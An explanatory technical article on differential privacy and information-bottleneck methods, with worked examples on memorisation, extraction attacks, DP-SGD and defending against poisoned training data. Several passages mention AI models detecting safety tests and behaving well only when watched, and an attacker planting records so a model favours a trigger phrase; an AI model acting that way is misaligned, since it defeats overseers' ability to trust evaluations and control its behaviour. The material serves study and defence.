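# Differential privacy and mutual-information minimisation as limits on what a learned model reveals or depends on

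## What a model can reveal and what it can depend on

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts a set of examples well. This moves information from the examples into the weights. Much of that information is what the developer wants, but some of it is private or would be unfair to act on. Differential privacy and mutual-information minimisation are mathematical techniques for limiting what a model reveals or depends on. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. Mutual-information minimisation limits how much information the model's internal processing of an input carries about a variable the designer has chosen, such as a person's sex. Researchers developed both to protect personal data and make automated decisions fairer. Some people who work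 on AI safety now propose similar tools for keeping information about an AI system's overseers out of the system.

### Four things one may want to limit

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its own files. It may want to protect a single training record, such as a patient's discharge note. If it also uses the model to sort job applications, it may want to keep the model from relying on an attribute of the input, such as the applicant's sex, even though the applicant is not in the training data. The model will also learn facts about a whole population, such as that smokers in the region have more lung disease, which can affect smokers who were never patients at the hospital. Some population facts are sensitive too, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists property inference, the recovery of facts about a training set as a whole, among the privacy attacks on machine learning.

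The remaining target is a fact about the system's own situation, such as whether a request comes from a safety test or a real user. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) mentions models' ability to detect evaluations as one reason tests may fail to predict behaviour in deployment.

Information about any of these can be in the weights, the representation or the output. The weights stay the same from one user to the next. The representation is the set of internal numbers that a model computes from an input and uses to produce its output, and it exists only while the model handles that input. If the model retains the patient's note after training, the note is stored in the weights. The applicant's sex arrives with the application and is in the representation, whether or not it shows in the output. For testing, the weights contain what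 the model learned from its training text about how tests look, and the representation contains information about whether the current request looks like one.

Where a model reveals information, whether in its weights or its outputs, matters because different people have access to each. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorisation from extraction. Training text is memorised if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way at all, and extracted if it comes out in the model's output. A passage can be in the weights even if there is no practical way to get it out by prompting.

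### Revealing is not depending

A model reveals a fact if someone who observes the model can infer it, and depends on a fact if the model would behave differently were the fact different. People often confuse the two. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue that a long dispute about what differential privacy guarantees stems from this confusion.

In their example, Ada and her son Byron are considering joining a health survey about a genetic disease, and the organisers will use differential privacy to compute the published result. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both entries carry information about her status. If an analyst conditions on Ada's entry, comparing cases where it reads "yes" with cases where it reads "no", Byron's entry will tend to differ too. The association between Ada's entry and the result can therefore be stronger than the guarantee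 for one entry would suggest. If an experimenter intervenes by overwriting Ada's entry and changing nothing else, the effect on the result will stay within the guaranteed bound, with no assumption needed about how relatives resemble each other. If the experimenter could change Ada's genes instead, the change would affect the result through both entries, and the effect could be twice as large.

Differential privacy limits dependence on a data point, but not everything an observer can work out about the person. Tschantz and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the privacy researcher Frank McSherry, say the guarantee covers secrets "from you", meaning those you hand over, but not all secrets "about you".

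The hospital's hiring model can also reveal something its output does not depend on. Suppose the output reflects only whether an applicant holds a nursing licence. Replacing "Mr" with "Ms" on the form does not change the output, so the output does not depend on the stated sex. But if most licence holders are women, the output still reveals a good deal about the applicant's sex.

A model's output can also depend on an attribute without revealing it. Suppose a program flips a coin once, keeps the result secret as a key, and uses the key to decide whether to report every applicant's sex truthfully or reversed. With the key fixed, changing an applicant's sex always changes the report, but someone who sees one report and lacks the key learns nothing about that applicant's sex. What a model reveals matters for breaches of confidence, while what it depends on matters for discrimination and for models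 that behave well only when tested.

### Measuring information

Revealing has a standard measure, which comes from information theory. It starts with entropy, the uncertainty in a random variable. For a variable S with probabilities p(s),

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

and the unit is the bit. Let S be the sex of an applicant, in a pool that is half women and half men. Then H(S) is 1 bit. In a pool with 90% women it would be 0.47 bits, since a guess would usually be right.

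The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)].

The divergence is zero only when P and Q agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. Let Z be the model's one-bit output, "licensed" or "not licensed", and suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in the pool hold a licence. An observer who sees "licensed" should raise their belief that the applicant is a woman from 50% to 80%. The divergence of the new belief from the old one is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits.

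Mutual information is the average of that shift over all the outputs the observer might see. Equivalently, it is the uncertainty about S that goes away when Z becomes known:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

Here H(S|Z) is 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is again 0.28 bits. The two figures coincide because "not licensed" shifts the belief by the same amount in the other direction. Because mutual information is an average, it can be low even when a system fully reveals some applicants' sex. A system that discloses the sex of one applicant in a thousand with certainty, and nothing about the rest, has a mutual information of only 0.001 bits.

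Conditional mutual information asks how much Z adds for an observer who already has some other variable Y:

I(S;Z|Y) = H(S|Y) − H(S|Y,Z).

If the observer already knows who holds a licence, the information that the hiring model's output adds about sex drops from 0.28 bits to zero. In the secret-key example, the information rises from zero bits for an outsider to one bit for anyone who holds the key. A claim that a representation contains "no information" about an attribute is therefore incomplete unless it states what the observer already knows.

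*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses conditional mutual information to separate what a model has learned about its training data from what it has learned about the population the data came from. A model that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100" may have learned arithmetic rather than memorised that line of its training text. The paper therefore defines unintended memorisation as H(X|Θ) − H(X|Θ,Θ̂), where X is the dataset, Θ the process that generated the data and Θ̂ the trained model. Conditioning on Θ removes the information that follows from the general process and leaves what is specific to the dataset. In practice there is only one dataset and one model, not a distribution over either, so the paper estimates unintended memorisation by measuring how many fewer bits a text takes to encode when the trained model is available in addition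 to a strong reference model.

One theorem about mutual information matters more than any other for what follows. Suppose that a system computes T from Z, perhaps with some added randomness, and has no other access to S. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(S;T) ≤ I(S;Z).

No later computation can add information about the source. By the chain rule, the information that Z and T jointly carry about S equals both I(S;Z) + I(S;T|Z) and I(S;T) + I(S;Z|T). Since T depends on S only through Z, I(S;T|Z) is zero, which leaves I(S;T) = I(S;Z) − I(S;Z|T). The subtracted term cannot be negative, so I(S;T) cannot exceed I(S;Z). For example, if a faulty printer reverses one in ten of the hiring model's outputs at random, the information falls from 0.28 bits to about 0.17, and no analysis of the printout can recover the difference.

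Designers therefore care about the representation, because a limit there covers every output that the model computes from it alone. The limit no longer covers an output that also draws on a retrieved document or on a second copy of the input that bypasses the representation. The theorem also concerns the amount of information, not how easy it is to read. Later processing can make a scrambled attribute plain without adding information, so a simple predictor's failure to find the attribute does not show that it is absent.

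### Attacks, and how much language models memorise

Membership inference attacks try to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. They typically work because models tend to predict their training examples somewhat better than comparable text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest known versions against models of up to 1 billion parameters. They found that it can succeed, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

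In attribute inference, an attacker tries to recover a characteristic that a person has not disclosed, using a model's output or representation and any information the attacker already has. This does not require the person's data to be in the training set. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, point out that a model may produce a personal detail by predicting it from demographics or other people's data, and that such inferences can include sexual orientation or political views.

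Training-data extraction recovers the training text itself, usually by prompting. The common test is to give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

A match in that test can be a coincidence or an artefact of the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked a model to repeat passages, and it repeated training and non-training passages equally well. They also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt that elicits a target sentence. It worked equally well on a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

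Their remedy is to run the same procedure on matched text that the model cannot have seen, and to count only what exceeds that baseline. They applied it to OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from that corpus, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 7.5% of cases. The rate was about 1.8% for comparable passages written after the cutoff, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. Coincidental matches are very rare at 50 tokens, where Barmina and colleagues give the same study's rates as 0.74% for passages from the corpus and 0.02% for later ones.

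The 50-token rate looks small, partly because it counts only exact copies in the model's single most likely continuation. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested 10,000 Wikipedia sequences on the same model and got 0.61% on that strict count. When they counted every continuation the model would produce at least once in a thousand tries, and allowed up to five token edits, the rate rose to at least 2.57%. The rate for text from after the cutoff stayed near zero throughout. So language models do memorise some of their training text, and the usual test understates how much.

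Large language models cannot memorise most of their training text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters, several times larger than any they trained, could store about 3.6 gigabytes. A developer may train such a model on about 7 terabytes of text.

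The memorised text is very unevenly spread, however. In their study of copyrighted books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the sequences they sampled from a large book collection, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. They also extracted a near-perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel by prompting the model with the book's first few words. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author is suing Meta, was extractable. The owner of a particular text can therefore learn almost nothing from an average rate about how much of that text a model has memorised.

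A model can also reveal training text without an attacker. Barmina and colleagues checked the outputs of three open models against their complete training corpora. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, between 0.4% and 2.8% of outputs contained a training passage of 50 tokens or more, compared with 9% to 14% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, OLMo 3 32B reached 41%. Most of those long matches were code and coding exercises, which are less sensitive than a discharge note. These were base models, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that training could raise or lower the rates.

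Three proposals address different parts of this problem. Differential privacy limits memorisation by bounding each record's influence on the weights. A designer who worries that a model will encode the applicant's sex can minimise the information in the representation, for example with an information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps what the task needs and penalises the rest. The most ambitious proposal is to keep an AI system ignorant of its overseers, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour to who is watching or when. The three proposals mostly do not restrict facts about whole populations, since learning such facts is usually the reason for training a model.

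## The case for bounding each record's influence: differential privacy

A randomised procedure, such as a survey method or a training algorithm, is differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a set amount. Nobody can confirm this by looking at a finished model, because it depends on every model that training might have produced and how likely each one was.

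Researchers wanted such a definition because simpler protections had failed. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes two cases in which a data holder had removed the names from its records. One researcher found the governor of Massachusetts in medical records by matching them against the public voter roll, and others identified Netflix subscribers in published viewing histories by comparing them with a public film website. Publishing only totals is not safe either. If a hospital publishes how many of its patients carry the sickle cell trait and how many patients not named X carry it, anyone can subtract to learn X's status. In each case the attacker combined one release with another source, and a data holder cannot foresee everything that other people know or will publish later.

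### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the paper that introduced differential privacy in 2006, compare pairs of neighbouring datasets. Two datasets are neighbours if one contains all the records of the other and exactly one more. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible results,

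Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E].

The probabilities come only from M's own random choices. Because D and D′ can swap places, the bound limits decreases as well as increases.

Suppose E is the set of models that give a particular patient's diagnosis when someone types the patient's name. If training without the patient's discharge note produces such a model with probability 1 in 1,000, perhaps by a lucky guess, then training with the note at ε = 1 produces one with probability at most 2.7 in 1,000. The note can multiply the probability by at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, and by at most about 3,000 at ε = 8. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice of ε to policy. A large ε does not prove that a procedure leaks. Dwork and Roth point out that failing the definition at ε = 15 means only that some result is over 3 million times more likely on one dataset than on its neighbour, and that result and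 those datasets may never occur in practice.

A procedure must use randomness to meet the definition, unless it ignores its data. If a deterministic procedure gives different results on two datasets, then changing the first dataset into the second one record at a time must change the result at some step. At that step, a result has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on its neighbour, which no finite ε permits.

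Most work on machine learning uses a looser version, which also dates from 2006 and adds a small allowance δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

With δ = 0 this is the original definition, called pure differential privacy. Even a small δ can allow full disclosure. Suppose a hospital with 100,000 notes publishes each note in full with probability 1 in 100,000. This satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, yet on average it exposes one patient completely. Pure differential privacy rules it out, because a note has some chance of being published if it is in the dataset and none if it is not. Dwork and colleagues object to such a "lottery", which sacrifices a few people each time but would barely show up in a measure based on averages. The usual advice is to set δ far below one divided by the number of records. Even then, as Mironov (2017) explains in *Rényi Differential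 Privacy*, the same ε and δ can describe both a procedure that occasionally reveals a little more than ε allows and one that occasionally reveals everything.

Some authors instead define neighbours as datasets of equal size that differ in one record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure's ε can be up to twice as large under this definition as under the add-or-remove one.

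### Randomised response

Survey researchers have had a differentially private way to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour since the 1960s. Each respondent privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, as is the corresponding ratio for "no" answers, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

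Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a respondent did or did not break the law. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 3, from 1:1 to 3:1, so the observer's belief that the respondent broke the law rises from 50% to 75%, the highest any answer can take it. An observer who started at 10% would end at 25% at most. Mironov states the general rule that a result from an ε-differentially private procedure changes the relative odds of two neighbouring datasets by a factor of at most e^ε.

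This rule compares datasets that differ in one record while the rest stay fixed. If relatives such as Ada and Byron both answer, the belief of an observer who sees both answers can move further than 3/4. Dwork and colleagues therefore note that limiting how far an observer's belief about a person can move requires some assumption about what the observer believed beforehand.

The survey remains useful because the organisers know the probabilities of the coin flips. If a fraction p of respondents would truthfully say "yes", the expected fraction of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so the organisers double the observed fraction and subtract 1/2. With 350 "yes" answers from 1,000 people, they estimate that 200 people, or 20%, did the thing in question. The coin flips give that estimate a standard error of about 27 people.

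### Noise scaled to sensitivity

Respondents who trust the organisers can hand over their true answers. The organisers then count exactly and add noise only to the total they publish. The noise they need depends on the total's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change it. A count has a sensitivity of 1. The sum of all patients' bills has no limit on its sensitivity unless the hospital caps each bill before adding it, in which case the sensitivity is the cap.

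The 2006 paper used noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

h(y) = (1/2b) e^(−|y|/b), with b = sensitivity/ε.

If one more person says "yes", the true count rises by 1 and the curve of possible published values shifts by 1. This changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires. For ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, compared with 27 for the coin-flip survey with the same ε.

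The noise does not grow with the number of people, so it matters less as a dataset gets larger. Dwork and Roth give the example of counting how many participants in the 2010 US census, which covered over 300 million people, had each of 10,000 first names. Each person has one first name and so affects only one count. At ε = 1, there is a 95% chance that none of the counts is off by more than about 12.

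Training algorithms usually add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. The curve falls so steeply far from its centre that the ratio between the heights of two shifted copies grows without limit, so Gaussian noise never satisfies pure differential privacy. The allowance δ covers the rare values that fall that far out. Gaussian noise has an advantage when a procedure publishes many numbers at once. The Laplace method scales its noise to the sum of the changes that one record can make to all the numbers, whereas the Gaussian method scales it to the straight-line distance those changes move the whole set. If one record can shift each of a million numbers by 1, the sum is 1,000,000 and the distance is 1,000.

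### Side knowledge, later use and repeated releases

The definition puts no condition on what an attacker already knows. It holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it covers an attacker who knows every record but one and wants to find out whether the last record is there. An attacker may learn a great deal about a person from a voter roll, a film website or a file that leaks ten years later, but none of these changes the probability ratio, which depends only on the procedure and its random choices. Those random choices must stay secret, however, because anyone who knows exactly how much noise the hospital added can subtract it.

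Further processing of the result cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the records again. Any conclusion someone might draw corresponds to a set of results that lead to it, and the definition already bounds the probability of every set. The data-processing inequality is the counterpart of this property for mutual information. If a hospital trains its language model with differential privacy, the bound on the weights covers both publication of the weights and every answer the model gives.

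The bound also applies to what others do after seeing the result, such as an insurer's or employer's decision. One person's choice to contribute a record changes the probability of any such action by a factor of at most e^ε. Dwork and Roth argue that, when ε is small, people should therefore be almost indifferent between taking part and staying out, as far as future harm is concerned. This is the strongest practical argument for the definition, since it holds for any harm a person has in mind, including harms the data holder has not thought of.

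Privacy losses accumulate when several procedures use the same person's data, which researchers call composition. If two hospitals each publish an ε-differentially private statistic and a patient has records at both, the two releases together satisfy the definition with 2ε. Some accumulation is unavoidable, since someone who receives many separately noised answers to the same question can average the noise away.

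Simple addition is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that every release reveals as much as it possibly can and always in the same direction. If one accepts a small extra allowance δ′, then k releases with ε each have a combined epsilon of

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

For small ε this grows roughly with the square root of k. Dwork and Roth imagine a man whose data end up in 10,000 databases over his lifetime, each run without knowledge of the others. If each database uses an ε of about 1/800, his total privacy loss stays near 1, with about a one in 80 trillion chance of exceeding it. Adding up the ε values would give a total of 12.5.

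The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records that change together, a property called group privacy. For k records, ε becomes kε, because changing one dataset into the other takes up to k steps between neighbours, and each step contributes a factor of at most e^ε. Dwork and Roth note that this cannot be improved to growth proportional to the square root of k. In the looser version, the allowance δ also grows, to k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ, which quickly becomes large.

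A stated ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit of protection, meaning what counts as one record. Suppose the hospital treats each note as a record and trains with ε = 0.1. A patient with 40 notes is then protected only at ε = 4, which allows those notes to change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to about 55. Dwork and Roth observe that protecting each rating separately in a film recommendation system can hide whether someone watched a particular film without hiding that the person loves Westerns. Protecting a user's whole history would hide both, but it requires more noise for the same ε.

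### Training a neural network with differential privacy

A neural network learns by repeatedly measuring its error on a batch of examples. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights would increase the error fastest, and training moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The most obvious way to protect the examples would be to add noise to the finished weights. But in general nobody has a tight bound on how far one example can shift the weights over thousands of steps, and noise scaled to the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, limit each example's influence at every step instead. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, repeats these operations until training ends:

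1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters it independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clip each gradient. If g is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C by dividing it by ‖g‖/C. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
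5. Update the weights by taking a small step against this noisy average.
6. Add the privacy loss of the step to a running total, which must stay within a budget.

One of their experiments uses C = 4, L = 600 and σ = 4. A gradient of length 20 shrinks to length 4, and one of length 3 passes through unchanged. However unusual an example is, it can move the average by at most 4/600, or about 0.007. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 16/600, or about 0.027, which is enough to hide any one example's contribution. A direction that hundreds of examples share can still outweigh the noise, particularly over many steps, because the noise from different steps partly cancels.

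Clipping, like the cap on hospital bills, limits a sensitivity that would otherwise be unbounded. It also distorts training. If C is too low, the average of the clipped gradients may point in quite a different direction from the true average, and if C is too high, the algorithm has to add more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

Random sampling strengthens the guarantee because an example that is not in the batch has no effect on that step, and an attacker does not know which examples were in the batch. When each example has a 1% chance of selection, the epsilon for one step falls to roughly 1% of what it would be if the attacker knew the example was in the batch.

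The total ε depends heavily on how one adds up the steps. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best composition theorem then available gave ε = 9.34, which permits a factor of about 11,000. Abadi and colleagues proved a total of ε = 1.26, a factor of 3.5, through a tighter analysis of the same training run with the same noise.

Their method keeps track of the distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a result's probabilities on two neighbouring datasets. Mironov turned this idea into a definition of its own, Rényi differential privacy. It limits the Rényi divergence between the distributions P and Q of results on neighbouring datasets,

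D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over results drawn from Q. As the order α approaches 1 this becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an average, and as α grows without limit it becomes the largest log ratio, which pure differential privacy bounds. For Gaussian noise the formula is simple. *Combinatorial Privacy* (2026) derives it as α · (sensitivity)²/(2σ²), where σ is here the standard deviation of the noise. Divergences of the same order add up over releases, and the analyst converts the sum into an epsilon once, at the end, by adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) and choosing the α that gives the lowest total. Suppose a hospital publishes 100 counts, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 50. For δ = 0.00001 this method gives a total ε of about 1, while the square-root formula gives about 7. The older formula loses so much because it reduces each release to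 one pair of ε and δ before combining them. As *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) shows, the combined privacy loss of many Gaussian releases is itself exactly Gaussian, and one pair of numbers cannot express that.

DP-SGD's guarantee holds even if an attacker has the final weights, knows exactly how the training worked and supplied every training record except the one being protected. It also holds if the attacker has seen every intermediate version of the weights, because composition treats the result of each step as public.

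The 2016 experiments used small models. On a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, a network reached 98.3% accuracy without privacy, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. On small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, a comparable model reached about 80% without privacy, 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. The loss of accuracy was tolerable for the digits but larger for the photographs at the same ε, and it remained unclear how well the method would work for language models.

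The theorem covers the algorithm as written, and the software may differ from it. Abadi and colleagues assume that each batch is an independent random sample, but note that in practice programmers shuffle the examples and cut the list into batches for efficiency. The stated ε is then for a slightly different procedure from the one that trained the model. Trying several settings on the same data and keeping the best also adds privacy loss, which developers should count. Dwork and Roth warn that because computers store numbers with limited precision, rounding can make a result that is possible with one dataset impossible with its neighbour, which breaks the guarantee. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), a draft, sets out Rényi differential privacy and its composition theorem in a system that checks each proof by computer. This can remove doubts about the mathematics,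 but not about whether a developer's code follows it, which is one reason researchers also attack real implementations to measure what they leak.

### Poisoned training data

The limit on dependence that Tschantz and colleagues describe has a direct use in security. In a poisoning attack, someone plants or alters training records so that the model will misbehave. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply group privacy to this threat. Let D be the clean dataset and D* the same dataset after an attacker has changed k records. Under pure differential privacy, for every set E of possible models,

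Pr[M(D*) ∈ E] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ E].

Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's hiring model to favour every applicant who uses a certain phrase, and training on the clean data would produce such a model one time in a million. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who changes ten records can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million. If the attacker changes a hundred records, the limit is 2.2%.

Ma and colleagues use the term cost for a measure of how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. An attacker who changes k records cannot reduce the expected cost below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. To cut it to a tenth at ε = 0.1, the attacker has to change at least 24 records. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the whole training set and the training algorithm, as long as the noise remains unpredictable. The main attraction of this defence is that the developer does not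 need to recognise the poisoned records, which a careful attacker will make look ordinary.

The numbers depend on how neighbours are defined. If ε refers to adding or removing a record, a planted record counts as one change, but an altered record counts as two. The factor for k altered records is then at most e^(2kε), which is nearly 500 million for a hundred records at ε = 0.1.

The bound is also weaker when δ is above zero, as it is for DP-SGD. Ma and colleagues show that their theorem then does not rule out an attacker with enough records reducing the cost to zero, which is impossible under pure differential privacy. For the training run with ε = 1.26 and δ = 0.00001, the general formula for group privacy gives no limit once there are nine planted records, because the allowance exceeds 1. A finer analysis of Gaussian noise may extend the protection somewhat. Still, a guarantee that protects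 one person's privacy well offers little proven protection against an attacker who can contribute dozens of records.

Ma and colleagues also built attacks against two simple kinds of differentially private learner. The attacks worked when they could change enough records, but did less damage than the theoretical bound permits. The learners may be safer than the bound guarantees, or a stronger attack may exist.

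### Population facts and repeated facts

Dwork (2011) uses the example of a smoker called Mary to show the kind of harm that differential privacy does not prevent. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. Differential privacy allows this, because the harm comes from the finding and would occur whether or not her data were in the study. The finding also helps her, because it leads her to join a programme to stop smoking. Dwork and Roth hold that the study did not leak her information, although the insurer now knows more about her. They add that a survey may link a private trait so closely to a visible one that others can infer the private trait, and that this would not violate differential privacy either.

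Dwork and Roth argue that no useful study could satisfy a stricter definition requiring that an analyst learn nothing new about anyone. If an analyst wrongly believes that everybody has two left feet, a database that shows otherwise changes the analyst's beliefs about every person in it. Group privacy also implies that if ε is much smaller than one divided by the number of records, even replacing the whole dataset hardly changes the result, so the analyst learns nothing useful from the data. Any setting of ε that allows useful learning must therefore reveal patterns that enough records share. For the hospital's hiring model, one such pattern may be that past recruiters preferred men. The model can learn this from thousands of records under differential privacy, and can then rely on the sex of each new applicant.

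A secret about one person can also get through if many records repeat it. Suppose a hundred staff emails mention that a certain patient has HIV, and the hospital trains its model at ε = 0.1 with each email as a record. Any single email can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of at most about 1.1, but all hundred together can change it by up to e^10, or about 22,000. An observer who thought the diagnosis had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true could end up 96% sure of it without any breach of the guarantee, though the model may reveal much less than the bound permits. In the looser version with δ = 0.00001, the additive allowance for a hundred records is about 20, and since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee no longer limits anything. The definition does not distinguish a hundred emails about one patient from a hundred patients' files that show the effects of smoking.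 The hospital could treat everything that mentions the patient as a single record, but it would first have to find all hundred emails, including any that do not name the patient.

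## The case for minimising information in the representation

Differential privacy does not stop the hospital's hiring model from relying on an applicant's sex. Deleting sex from the form would not prevent this either, because a first name or a gap for maternity leave can reveal it. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty for a shopper who agrees to share her purchases but wants to hide her age, which the purchases may reveal. A designer can instead let the model read every field and limit how much information passes into the representation it uses to make its decision.

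### The information bottleneck

The oldest version of this idea comes from data compression. Standard lossy compression theory requires a measure of how bad each possible error is, and often nobody can supply one. For speech, defining that measure would require knowing which parts of a sound matter to a listener. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed choosing a second variable instead and defining the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about that variable. If the second variable is the transcript of a recording, only information about the words is relevant. The transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so most of the information in the recording can be discarded.

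Let X be the input, Y the variable that the task requires the model to predict, and Z the representation. An encoder, which may use randomness, turns X into Z. The information bottleneck chooses the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y).

The first term measures how much information Z keeps about the input. The second measures how much Z provides about the task, which cannot exceed I(X;Y) by the data-processing inequality. The number β is the maximum number of bits about the input worth keeping to gain one bit about the task. At β = 0 the best encoder sends every input to the same point, and as β grows it preserves finer detail.

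Suppose the hospital's form records only an applicant's sex and whether they hold a nursing licence. As before, half the applicants are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are licensed. The task is to predict who may legally work as a nurse, which depends only on the licence. A representation that copies the form keeps 1.72 bits about the input and provides 1 bit about the task, so it scores 1.72 − β. One that keeps only the licence scores 1 − β, which is lower, and so better, at every β. It also beats an empty representation, which scores zero, whenever β is above 1. The bottleneck therefore discards all information about sex except the 0.28 bits that the licence reveals.

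Tishby and colleagues also found the form of the best encoder:

p(z|x) = [p(z)/N(x,β)] · exp(−β · D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))),

where N is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence compares what the input implies about Y with what the code z implies about Y. Two applicants whose forms imply the same thing about Y are treated identically, however much the forms differ otherwise. The right-hand side itself depends on the encoder, so Tishby and colleagues solve the equation by repeated approximation, starting from a known table of the probabilities of every pair of X and Y. Nobody has such a table for images or text.

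### A version for neural networks

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces the mutual-information terms that a neural network cannot compute with bounds that it can. It applies β to the term for information kept about the input, rather than to the prediction term as in the original information bottleneck, so a large β means strong compression.

The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average divergence of p(z|x), the distribution of representations for one input, from p(z), their distribution over all inputs. The difficulty is p(z), because computing it means averaging the encoder over every input that could occur. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution r(z) in its place. Since log[p(z|x)/r(z)] equals log[p(z|x)/p(z)] + log[p(z)/r(z)], taking averages gives

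average of D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z)) ≥ I(X;Z).

The extra divergence cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on I(X;Z) for any choice of r. The bound is loose if r is far from the true p(z).

For the task, they train a decoder q(y|z) to predict Y from Z. By a similar argument, I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) plus the average of log q(y|z). H(Y) does not depend on the network, so reducing the decoder's ordinary prediction error raises this lower bound. The complete training objective is to minimise

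prediction error + β · average of D(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

In the experiments, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the representation. It then draws z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. Because ε does not depend on μ or σ, training can compute how a small change in either would affect the error. With r also a standard bell curve, each number adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats to the penalty, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every input, the penalty is zero and the number carries no information. An input with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 gives a penalty of about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits.

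Alemi and colleagues tested this on the same handwritten-digit dataset that Abadi and colleagues used for DP-SGD. Their network misclassified 1.13% of the test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the bound on I(X;Z) was between roughly 10 and 100 bits, for images of 784 pixels each. Errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where Z carried less than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, too little to distinguish ten digits. So a network can discard most of the information in an image and still classify it well, although researchers dispute whether deep networks compress their inputs when training does not penalise I(X;Z).

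### What a general cap does for secrecy

A cap on I(X;Z) limits leakage about every attribute of the input at once. If S can affect Z only through X, the data-processing inequality gives

I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

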